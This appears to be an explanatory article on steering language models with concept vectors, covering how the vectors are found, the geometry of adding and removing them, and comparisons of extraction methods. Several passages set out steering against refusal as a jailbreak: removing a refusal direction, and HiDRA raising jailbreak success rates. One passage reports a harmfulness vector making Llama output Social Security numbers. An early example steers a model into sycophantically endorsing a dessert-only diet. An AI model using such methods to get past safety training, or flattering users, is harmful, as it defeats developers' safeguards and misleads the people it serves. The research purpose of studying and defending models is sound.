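# Steering language models with concept vectors to expose weaknesses, reduce misaligned behaviour and raise capability

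## What is a concept vector, and what does adding one do?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents an idea or behaviour inside a language model, such as refusal, deception, Shakespearean English or the Golden Gate Bridge. The numbers define a direction in the space of the model's activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes between receiving a prompt and producing the next word. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to those activations while the model generates text, which tends to shift the text towards the idea, or subtracting it, which tends to shift the text away. Steering does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and it lasts only as long as the researcher keeps adding or subtracting the vector.

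Many papers call a concept vector a "steering vector" or a "direction", and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives "activation engineering" and "representation engineering" as two names for the same field. Some writers also use "steering" for prompts and instructions, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the word only for changes to activations while the model runs, which is its usual meaning in work on concept vectors.

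Researchers use concept vectors to expose weaknesses by steering a model past its safety training to see what it would otherwise refuse to produce. They also use them to reduce misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the model's developers did not intend and would reject, such as deceiving users. A third use is to raise capability by steering a model towards better answers on a task, such as translating code between programming languages.

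### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "truthfulness" might be split into "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) uses 768 numbers per token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 has 96.

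Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second, a small network usually called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention output + MLP output

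A token's activation at any depth is therefore the sum of its initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. After the last layer, a final step converts the sum into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

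This design makes steering simple to carry out. Layers pass on their results by adding vectors to a shared sum, so a researcher can steer the model by adding one more vector halfway through the layers. The added vector can affect the output directly, because it remains in the sum that the final step converts into probabilities, and indirectly, because it changes the input to all the later layers. Attention can also carry its effects to later tokens.

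### The steering rule

The intervention fits on one line:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

Adding a concept vector changes the activation h of one token at one layer to h′ = h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gave an early example with a model from Meta. The user proposed eating only dessert at every meal and asked for an opinion. With a vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) added at strength 2, the model called the plan a great idea. At strength −2, it pointed to the sugar and fat in desserts and declined to recommend the diet.

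The rule doesn't specify where to add the vector. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, learned a separate vector for each layer and added it at every layer and every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) added a single vector at layer 40 only, also at every token. The study always had the model pick its most likely next token, so that any difference between two outputs had to come from α, and used a run with α at zero as the control. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. Researchers repeat the addition at successive tokens because the model computes a new activation for each one. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), steering at successive positions lets the vector influence the whole response.

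Experimenters who steer at a single layer usually choose one near the middle. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested the choice of layer in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* by searching for vectors that would make GPT-2 write one particular sentence. They scored the match with BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. Vectors added at the sixth or seventh of the model's twelve layers scored above 99, compared with 34 for vectors added to the initial token vectors and 7 for vectors added just before the final output. They suspect that the initial token vectors hold only low-level information about words, and that after the last layer the model has too little computation left to use the addition.

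Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers, because the size of the change also depends on the vector's length. Some researchers scale every concept vector to length one before multiplying it by the strength, while others keep the raw vector. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones and adds the difference unscaled. The length of that vector is the distance between the two averages. This may be large, so a strength of 1 with a raw vector can change the activations more than a strength of 10 with a vector of length one.

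### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Let a token's activation be (2, 1) and the concept vector be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

The component of the activation along the vector measures how far the activation already extends in the concept's direction. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with strength 5 adds five times the vector, or (3, 4), so the new activation is (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). Its component along the vector is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Steering has increased this component by exactly the steering strength and left the component at right angles to the vector unchanged.

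In a real model, the directions of other concepts need not be at right angles to the one a researcher steers, so steering can unintentionally change the components along those directions. If a second concept had the direction (1, 0), its component would also have risen, from 2 to 5.

Researchers can also use a concept vector to monitor a model without changing its activations. They compute the activation's component along the vector for each token as the model runs, and treat a high value as a sign that the concept is present. Monitoring and steering both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions.

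### Adding a component and removing it

Subtracting a concept vector is not the same as taking the concept out. Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, however much or little of the concept it contained. Removal, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation, first measures the component and then subtracts precisely that much:

new activation = old activation − (component along the vector) × concept vector

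The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the vector (0.6, 0.8). Removing it gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Clamping, another method, sets an activation's component along the vector to a chosen value, whatever it was before. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) clamped sparse autoencoder features. These are directions that a second network finds, without labels, by learning to rebuild the model's activations from a few of them at a time. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was clamped to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

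The operations come apart once there is a second activation to compare, say (4, 2), whose component along the same vector is 4.

| Operation | Activation (2, 1) becomes | Component | Activation (4, 2) becomes | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Add, strength 5 | (5, 5) | 7 | (7, 6) | 9 |
| Add, strength −5 | (−1, −3) | −3 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
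| Clamp at 7 | (5, 5) | 7 | (5.8, 4.4) | 7 |

Addition preserves the difference between the two activations along the concept's direction, while removal and clamping eliminate it, so this direction no longer gives later layers any information about which token had more of the concept. Adding the vector with a negative strength can also push the activation past zero towards whatever lies at the opposite end, which removal never does.

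Researchers add a vector to test whether more of the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and remove it to test whether the behaviour depends on the direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) likens removal to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient loses without it. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but removed it at every layer, because the running sum carries an addition through later layers, while a later layer can write a removed component back.

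### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

Much of the research on steering concerns refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers add this behaviour through further training after the main training, when they turn a text predictor into an assistant. A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are prompts, such as a role-play that disguises the request. Steering against refusal is also a jailbreak, but it leaves the prompt unchanged.

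To find out whether steering has changed a model's behaviour, researchers have to assess its outputs, often thousands of them. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This kind of search cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish, since neither contains such phrases, so they also used a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Their judge was Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, and it labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Panickssery and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, how much of the target behaviour an answer displayed. Scores depend on the judge and its instructions, so two papers that both report "less sycophancy" may not have measured the same thing.

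### Who can steer a model

Steering a model requires access to its activations while it runs. When a company offers a closed model through a website or a programming interface, users receive text, and the activations stay on the company's servers. Outsiders can therefore steer only open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, an announcement of research published in *Science* in February 2026, notes that the researchers could not test their method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

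Developers can steer their own closed models. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet and published the results without disclosing even the model's size. Almost everything the public knows about steering closed models comes from the companies that own them, and outside researchers cannot repeat those experiments unless the company gives them access.

### A short history

Researchers were doing arithmetic on networks' internal vectors before they used it to steer language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, where addition and subtraction captured some analogies, and to image generators from 2016, where a shift along one direction corresponded to a smile. Subramani and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 in 2022 and called the vectors they added "steering vectors". Each vector encoded a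 single sentence and had to be found by a separate optimisation run. They also made something closer to a concept vector by subtracting the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones. Adding the result at sufficient strength turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty".

In 2023, Turner and colleagues removed the need for optimisation. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference while the model completed new text. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They wanted to reach abilities that prompts leave unused. They hypothesised that a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain everything it needs for eloquent mathematics, but that no prompt may bring it out because the model has learned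 that eloquence and mathematics never occur together. Steering might activate both at once.

Later the same year, Zou and colleagues named representation engineering and extended the approach to honesty, emotion and power-seeking. Panickssery and colleagues then replaced Turner's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs, to average out the quirks of individual pairs. Recent papers often cite their work as Rimsky et al., 2024, using the first author's earlier surname.

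The technique reached a wider public in May 2024, when Anthropic put the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model, when asked how to spend ten dollars, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had only turned up one feature, without telling the model to play a part or training it on new data.

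Most earlier demonstrations covered a few concepts that the researchers had picked by hand. In February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin published "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models" in *Science*. They applied one procedure to hundreds of concepts, from fears and moods to famous people. They learned the vectors with recursive feature machines, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a predictor and reweights the input directions the predictor depends on most. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Radhakrishnan made a claim much like Turner's, saying that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed", and that steering can activate them in ways that prompting cannot.

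## How is a concept vector found?

Researchers find most concept vectors in three steps. First, they write some prompts that evoke the concept and some that don't. Next, they run the model on every prompt and record its activations at each layer. Finally, they fit a direction, usually one per layer, that separates the two sets of activations. The methods differ mainly in this last step, but the prompts and recorded activations determine what the direction represents, so no fitting method can make up for poorly chosen prompts.

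### Writing the prompts

Beaglehole and colleagues wanted a vector to distinguish Isaac Newton, the physicist, from Cam Newton, the American football player. They took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and placed each one under the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" They labelled a sentence about the laws of motion 1 and a sentence about rookie passing records 0. The question prompts the model to work out which Newton the sentence is about, and it can't be what separates the two sets because it is the same in both.

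For programming languages, each prompt contained a Python program, the first half of a second version, and an instruction to complete the second version. This version was in JavaScript in one set of prompts and in Python in the other. The method needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

Anything else that differs between the two sets can also end up in the vector. If the harmful requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a "harmfulness" vector will partly encode length. A single concept may also involve more than one direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted risk-taking vectors in nine ways, using contrasts that included task instructions, the model's own decisions and personality profiles. They found that largely separate directions control how a model describes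 its risk-taking and how much risk it takes. A vector learned from questionnaire answers could therefore change those answers without changing the behaviour much.

Whether real or invented text works better may depend on the concept. Beaglehole and colleagues found real text better for some concepts, including political positions and the two Newtons. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found invented text better for looping, a model's tendency to repeat itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its parameters, and the paper showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction for looping. Astra had built that direction from short invented texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than building it from Qwen's real outputs. This may be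 because short invented texts can differ in repetition and little else, while a vector for a public figure may need the variety of facts in an encyclopedia article.

### Choosing which activations to record

A prompt of 50 tokens produces 50 activations at every layer, but most fitting methods need just one per layer. Many researchers use the last token's activation, because attention only copies information forward, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues did this, as did *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026).

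The last token isn't always meaningful. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 204 prompts to find a vector for whether a model takes its situation to be a test or real use. Activations read at a fixed position often came from the marker that ends a text or from padding, the filler that brings prompts to equal length. The researchers instead read the activation at the closing parenthesis of the model's multiple-choice answer, and located that token separately for each model.

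Another option is to average the activations over a whole response, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does. This removes much of the variation between tokens. However, steering acts on individual tokens, and two sets of responses may overlap token by token even when their averages separate cleanly.

### Difference in means

The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

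concept vector = average activation on prompts with the concept − average activation on prompts without it

One way to find a concept vector is to subtract the model's average activation on prompts without the concept from its average activation on prompts with it. The two sets of prompts need not be paired or equal in number, and the method requires no optimisation. Adding the vector at strength 1 to the activations without the concept shifts their average to exactly the average with it.

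When there is no natural set of prompts without the concept, a common substitute is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. This gives the same direction as the ordinary difference in means. If a share p of the examples shows the concept, the overall average is p times the average with the concept plus (1 − p) times the average without it. Subtracting this from the average with the concept leaves (1 − p) times the ordinary difference. For a concept that appears in a tenth of the examples, the vector is 10% shorter and needs a slightly higher steering strength.

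To compare difference in means with other methods, suppose again that each activation has only two numbers. The average activation is (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 2) with it. Within each set, the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Difference in means gives (2, 2), which points in the same direction as (1, 1), regardless of the variances.

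### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. To extract a concept vector with it, researchers pair each prompt that has the concept with one that lacks it and subtract the activations within each pair. They then flip the sign of a random half of these differences and take the first principal component. The flipping is necessary because the analysis normally starts by subtracting the average difference, which is the shift the researchers are looking for. With random signs, the average is close to zero, so the shift stays in the data as variation.

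With this method, noise can pull the vector away from the concept's direction. In the example, suppose the members of each pair vary independently of each other. The average squared difference along any direction is then the squared shift in that direction plus twice the variance, because both members of the pair contribute variance. Along (1, 1) this is 8 + 5 = 13. Along (2, 1) it is 7.2 + 6.8 = 14, the highest value for any direction, so the first principal component points along (2, 1), tilted towards the noisier of the two numbers.

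Well-matched pairs reduce this problem. If two prompts differ only in the concept, subtracting their activations cancels most of the noise, and the principal component moves back towards (1, 1). The component's sign is still arbitrary, so researchers need the labels to tell which end of the direction represents the concept.

### Linear and logistic regression

Regression fits a list of weights w so that w·x, the weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x, predicts the prompt's label. Linear regression sets w to minimise the squared differences between w·x and the labels, which are 0 or 1. Logistic regression uses 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) as the probability that the label is 1, and sets w to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In both cases, w is the concept vector.

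Regression gives less weight to noisy numbers. When the numbers vary independently, it divides each component of the difference in means by its variance, which gives (2/4, 2/1) = (0.5, 2) in the example. When they vary together, it multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. Logistic regression finds the same direction if both sets follow bell curves with equal spread. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the difference in means points in this optimal separating direction when activations scatter equally in all directions.

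The three directions differ in how well they detect the concept. The table assumes bell curves, sets of equal size and a cut-off halfway between the two averages.

| Method | Direction in the example | Activations sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | (2, 1) | 77% |
| Difference in means | (1, 1) | 81% |
| Regression | (0.5, 2) | 87% |

Regression may not find the best direction for steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* scales its logistic regression vector so that adding it at strength 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two averages, as measured along that vector. In the example, the scaled vector is about (0.59, 2.35). Adding it to (0, 0) gives an activation that the classifier scores the same as the concept's true average, (2, 2), even though the first number is much too low and the second is too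 high. If later layers use the first number, the model may receive less of the concept than the classifier's score suggests. On the other hand, the first number varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the larger change that difference in means makes to it may disturb other information. We can't tell from the geometry of the activations which effect matters more, because that depends on what the later layers do with each number.

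Regression needs labelled prompts, but they don't have to be paired. Linear regression also works with graded labels, such as star ratings. Regression can overfit because, with thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred prompts, infinitely many lists of weights can fit the labels perfectly. To reduce overfitting, researchers usually add a ridge penalty, which favours small weights, and choose its size by testing on held-back prompts.

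All of these methods can miss a concept that changes the spread of the activations but not their average. Suppose one number is −3 or 3 when the concept is present and −1 or 1 when it is absent. Both averages are zero, but the averages of the absolute values are 3 and 1. HiDRA, a method from Pham and colleagues, uses this idea. It multiplies activations by a large random matrix, applies a nonlinear function that contains an absolute-value term, adds a difference in means in the larger space and maps the result back to the original space. On open-weight models from 2024, it raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 6 percentage points over an ordinary difference-in-means method when steering every token.

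### The recursive feature machine

Beaglehole and colleagues also wanted to detect concepts that depend non-linearly on activations, while still getting a single direction to add. They used a recursive feature machine (RFM), which works as follows at each layer.

**Kernel regression.** The algorithm predicts the label of an activation z from its similarity to the n training activations x₁ to xₙ. The similarity falls as distance grows:

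K(x, z) = exp(−distance(x, z) / L), where distance(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))

L is the bandwidth, which sets how fast similarity declines. M is a square matrix that determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities:

f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ)

The coefficients have an exact solution, α = (K + μI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix and μ is the size of the ridge penalty.

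**The average gradient outer product.** The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the prediction changes as each number in the activation x increases. The algorithm calculates the gradient at every training activation, multiplies it by itself to form a matrix, and averages the matrices:

M = (1/n) × [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

For a gradient (a, b), the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ has rows (a², ab) and (ab, b²). A large entry in the average of these matrices means that a number, or a pair of numbers, strongly influences the prediction.

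The new M replaces the old one in the distance formula, and the algorithm fits the kernel regression again. The distance now gives more weight to differences along influential directions and less to differences along irrelevant ones. For example, two prompts about Isaac Newton may have distant activations because one concerns optics and the other his childhood. If that difference doesn't help predict the label, the reweighting brings them closer together. Beaglehole and colleagues repeated this process for eight rounds at each layer.

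The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction u of length 1 for which uᵀMu is largest. Since uᵀMu equals the average of (∇f·u)², this is the direction in which a small step changes the prediction most, in the mean-square sense. An eigenvector has no natural sign, so the sign is chosen to make the activations' components along u correlate positively with the labels.

For a linear predictor, the procedure gives the same direction as regression. If f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every point, so M = wwᵀ. Multiplying M by w gives wwᵀw = |w|²w, and multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to w gives zero. The top eigenvector is therefore w scaled to length 1. With the regression weights (0.5, 2), M has the rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4), and its top eigenvector points along (0.5, 2). An RFM can improve on regression only to the extent that the gradient varies between activations.

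The gradient does change in the earlier example, where a number was −3 or 3 with the concept and −1 or 1 without it. The square of that number predicts the concept well, and its gradient is −6 at −3 and 6 at 3. Both values give the same positive entry, 36, in the outer product, so an RFM can recover a direction that regression would miss. But a curved pattern like this is easier to use for detecting a concept than for steering. Because the concept lies at both ends of the direction, the sign is undetermined, and adding a fixed vector would push half of the activations out of the concept.

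An RFM can also learn from graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained one to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They then steered models along the resulting vector while asking them to review average versions of 100 items. As they varied the steering strength, the mean rating passed through moderate values as well as the extremes. Linear regression could also have used the ratings directly, but logistic regression, principal components and difference in means would have required splitting them into two groups first.

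### Directions that need no labelled prompts

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder first train it to produce a dictionary of features, then search the dictionary for a feature that matches the concept they want. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to write prompts for, and one dictionary can be used for many concepts. But training the autoencoder is a large job, and the dictionary may not contain a feature for the desired concept. Beaglehole and colleagues say the main challenge for this approach is isolating a specific concept.

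A model's own neurons can serve as a dictionary that takes less compute to obtain. A neuron is one unit in the small network inside each layer, and whenever it is active it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the token's activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with these vectors. They used either a Claude agent or a similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that most activated each neuron and what it contributed to the output. The selected vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

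### Training the vector by gradient descent

None of the methods above tests whether adding the vector produces the desired behaviour while fitting it. Gradient descent makes that test part of the fitting. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) follows a plain recipe. The researchers freeze the model's parameters, set the vector to zero and add it to the activations at one layer while the model processes example responses. They then adjust the vector in small steps to minimise

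loss(v) = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …]

where each p is the probability that the steered model gives to the token that actually comes next in the example. The optimiser changes the vector in whatever way makes the example responses more likely.

RFMs also use gradients, but of a separate predictor whose only input is activations. In this method, the gradient passes back through the model's own later layers, so training accounts for how those layers process the vector. In the two-number example, training would show whether changing the first number helps.

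Training a concept vector requires example responses that show the behaviour, and enough computing power to calculate gradients through the model many times. It usually takes several examples, although *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that one can be enough. A vector trained only to make certain responses more likely may damage other responses, so some researchers add a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities too much.

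*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a more elaborate objective called reference-free preference steering (RePS), which trains a vector on preferences between responses. The steering strength determines which response the model should prefer, so the same vector is trained both to promote a concept and to suppress it. A difference-in-means vector can also be added or subtracted, but its construction doesn't ensure that subtracting it will suppress the concept.

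### How the methods compared in February 2025

Beaglehole and colleagues compared five methods of finding a concept vector: RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, difference in means and principal components. They tested whether the vectors could steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight models from 2024, to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. The prompt asked for a different version of a Python program with the same functionality, without mentioning JavaScript, so the change of language had to come from steering. They tried several steering strengths for each model and selected the best.

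A simple check first counted words and symbols typical of each language, such as "elif" for Python and "console.log" for JavaScript, and marked a translation as failed unless it contained more from JavaScript than from Python. GPT-4o then rated the remaining translations from 1 to 5. RFM performed best overall, the regression methods outperformed difference in means, and principal components produced no valid translations.

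To check the judge, the researchers ran 15 randomly chosen programs that had scored 5. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases each, and the last did too after they removed an extra curly brace. This is good evidence that a 5 usually meant a working program, but weak evidence about lower scores, which also affect an average rating. When giving those scores, the judge might have been harsher on some kinds of error than on others.

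The ranking of methods did not carry over to human languages. When the same researchers steered the models to restate English sentences in Mandarin, German or Spanish, all five methods succeeded, with similar average ratings. The choice of method may matter most when the concept is hard to isolate, as when a JavaScript function shares its logic and many of its names with the Python original. By contrast, a Mandarin sentence shares almost no tokens with its English original.

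For Cam and Isaac Newton, the researchers compared RFM, linear regression and principal components on Llama-3.1-8B, using three questions. When the model was asked what Newton is known for and steered towards Cam with the RFM vector, it described a Carolina Panthers quarterback. With the principal-component vector, it described a basketball champion who played for the Los Angeles Lakers. With the linear regression vector, it credited Newton with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball. The researchers concluded that RFM had learned a more specific direction.

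There is only one answer per method and question, so these answers are illustrations. They are less one-sided than the conclusion suggests. Linear regression also produced a physicist, the author of *Opticks*, when the question was about Cam Newton's accomplishments and the steering was towards Isaac. The RFM answer to that question gave Isaac Newton's year of birth as 1646, whereas the unsteered model gave 1643 in answer to another question. The researchers did not mark 1646 as an error.

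Their detection results help show how much the non-linear predictor contributes. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B when each method used only its best layer. The benchmarks test detection of made-up statements (HaluEval and FAVA), harmful requests (AgentHarm) and toxic content (ToxicChat). F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The principal-component row uses Zou and colleagues' version of that method.

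| Method | HaluEval, accuracy | FAVA, accuracy | AgentHarm, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 91.6% | 63.9% | 0.814 | 0.566 |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 62.6% | 0.783 | 0.648 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 57.8% | 0.564 | 0.609 |
| Principal components | 77.3% | 54.5% | 0.667 | 0.160 |

RFM leads on two benchmarks and trails linear regression on the other two. The FAVA scores varied by three to five points between random splits of the data, more than the gap between RFM and linear regression. Combining all layers improved most of the results, and on HaluEval it brought RFM to 93.8% and logistic regression to 93.5%. Tuning may also account for some of the differences, because the researchers searched 30 combinations of settings for RFM and 11 for linear regression but left logistic regression at its software's defaults. The results are strong evidence against using principal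 components, but the evidence for choosing RFM over well-tuned linear regression comes mainly from the code ratings.

### Do trained vectors beat difference in means?

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) analysed difference in means, principal components and classifier weights within one framework and tested them on multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing. Difference in means performed best, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues had found it weaker than regression. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) cites Im and Li's result alongside a study that found difference in means less effective than earlier work had suggested, and concludes that the best method is not yet clear. Akar chose difference in means because it is simple and no alternative offered a clear improvement for the task.

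Neither Im and Li's comparison nor the one from February 2025 included vectors trained by gradient descent on the model's outputs. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that these vectors steer better than difference in means while preserving text quality and causing fewer unintended effects on other behaviours. Hewitt bases this on two earlier studies and a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026). The note's title refers to two choices that experiments often change together. The form of an intervention is what researchers do to the activations, such as adding a fixed vector. The estimator is the procedure used to find the vector's numbers. If a difference-in-means vector fails, the estimator may be at fault, and a trained vector added in the same way may still succeed.

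Gradient descent should have this advantage because it optimises the outputs on which researchers will later judge the vector, while difference in means optimises nothing. But Shone and Dunlap's results with untrained neuron vectors suggest that the advantage may not be large in every setting. Difference in means also takes much less compute, which matters when researchers need hundreds of vectors.

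Different methods can also find different directions with similar effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared difference-in-means and principal-component vectors for the same traits. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two vectors pointed about 123 degrees apart (cosine similarity −0.54), yet their effects on behaviour differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, below the researchers' equivalence threshold of 0.2. They concluded that extraction does not determine a unique steering direction. The comparison is informative only if both vectors changed the sentiment appreciably, because two vectors with no effect would also fall below the threshold.

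Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. A researcher who tested only one strength could easily mistake the vector for a representation of a single task.

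## How many concepts can be steered, and in which models?

The *Science* paper of February 2026 tested 512 concepts, whereas comparisons of extraction methods usually cover only a few. The concepts fell into five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, places a person might love, academic experts, and personas such as Aristotle and Elon Musk. GPT-4o generated the list of concepts and the training data. The researchers steered several open-weight models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", as quoted by UC San Diego.

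### How the test works

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reused the 512 concepts, training data and scoring from the *Science* paper. Radhakrishnan also co-led that paper, so this is not an independent replication.

Each training prompt asks for the model's thoughts on one of 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half of the prompts begin with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." An RFM then learns one concept vector per layer from the contrast between prompts with and without the prefix.

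To score a concept, the researchers steer the model at nearly every layer and ask it five questions, which differ by class of concept. One question for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?", to be answered in at most 20 words. GPT-4o scores each answer 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers repeat this at several steering strengths and keep the best score for each question. The concept's score is the average over the five questions.

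The resulting percentages are averages of these scores, although Davarmanesh and colleagues often describe them as shares of concepts steered. A result of 50% could mean that half of the concepts passed every question, or that every concept passed about half of the questions.

UC San Diego reports that finding a vector took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. Testing takes more work, because the judge has to evaluate 15,360 answers per model: five questions at each of six strengths for 512 concepts.

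### Other languages, combinations and degrees

The vectors in the *Science* paper transferred from English to other languages, including Chinese and Hindi, which suggests that they represent more than English vocabulary. A vector for the fear of marriage that only made the English word "marriage" more likely would do little to steer a conversation in Hindi.

Researchers can also combine concepts by adding their vectors. In the February 2025 version of their work, Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards harmfulness and Shakespearean English at once, and the model produced Social Security numbers in Shakespearean English. They also combined dishonesty with poetry. Two earlier studies had reported that adding a mixture of vectors at the same layer failed.

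The geometry suggests when a mixture should work. Let u and v be concept vectors of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding αu + βv raises an activation's component along u by

α + βc

If the vectors are at right angles, c is zero and each concept is added at full strength. With both strengths at 0.5, the mixture then moves the activation by 0.71, compared with 0.5 for either vector alone, so there is more risk of disrupting the text. If c is −0.3 at the same strengths, each component rises by only 0.35 because the vectors partly cancel each other. Mixing can fail even when c is small, since later layers may respond to the sum in ways that neither vector would produce alone. The published combinations are individual examples, which show that mixing can work but not how often.

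Steering a concept to a chosen degree is another problem. Beaglehole and colleagues could use their star-rating vector to make Llama pan a Harry Potter film, praise a student's poor homework, or give moderate average ratings over 100 items. But an average of three stars could come from 100 lukewarm reviews or from a mix of very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Steering* (2025) notes that existing methods rarely let users set a concept to a chosen point on a scale, and that controlling several concepts at once makes this harder.

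### Success depends on which token the vector comes from

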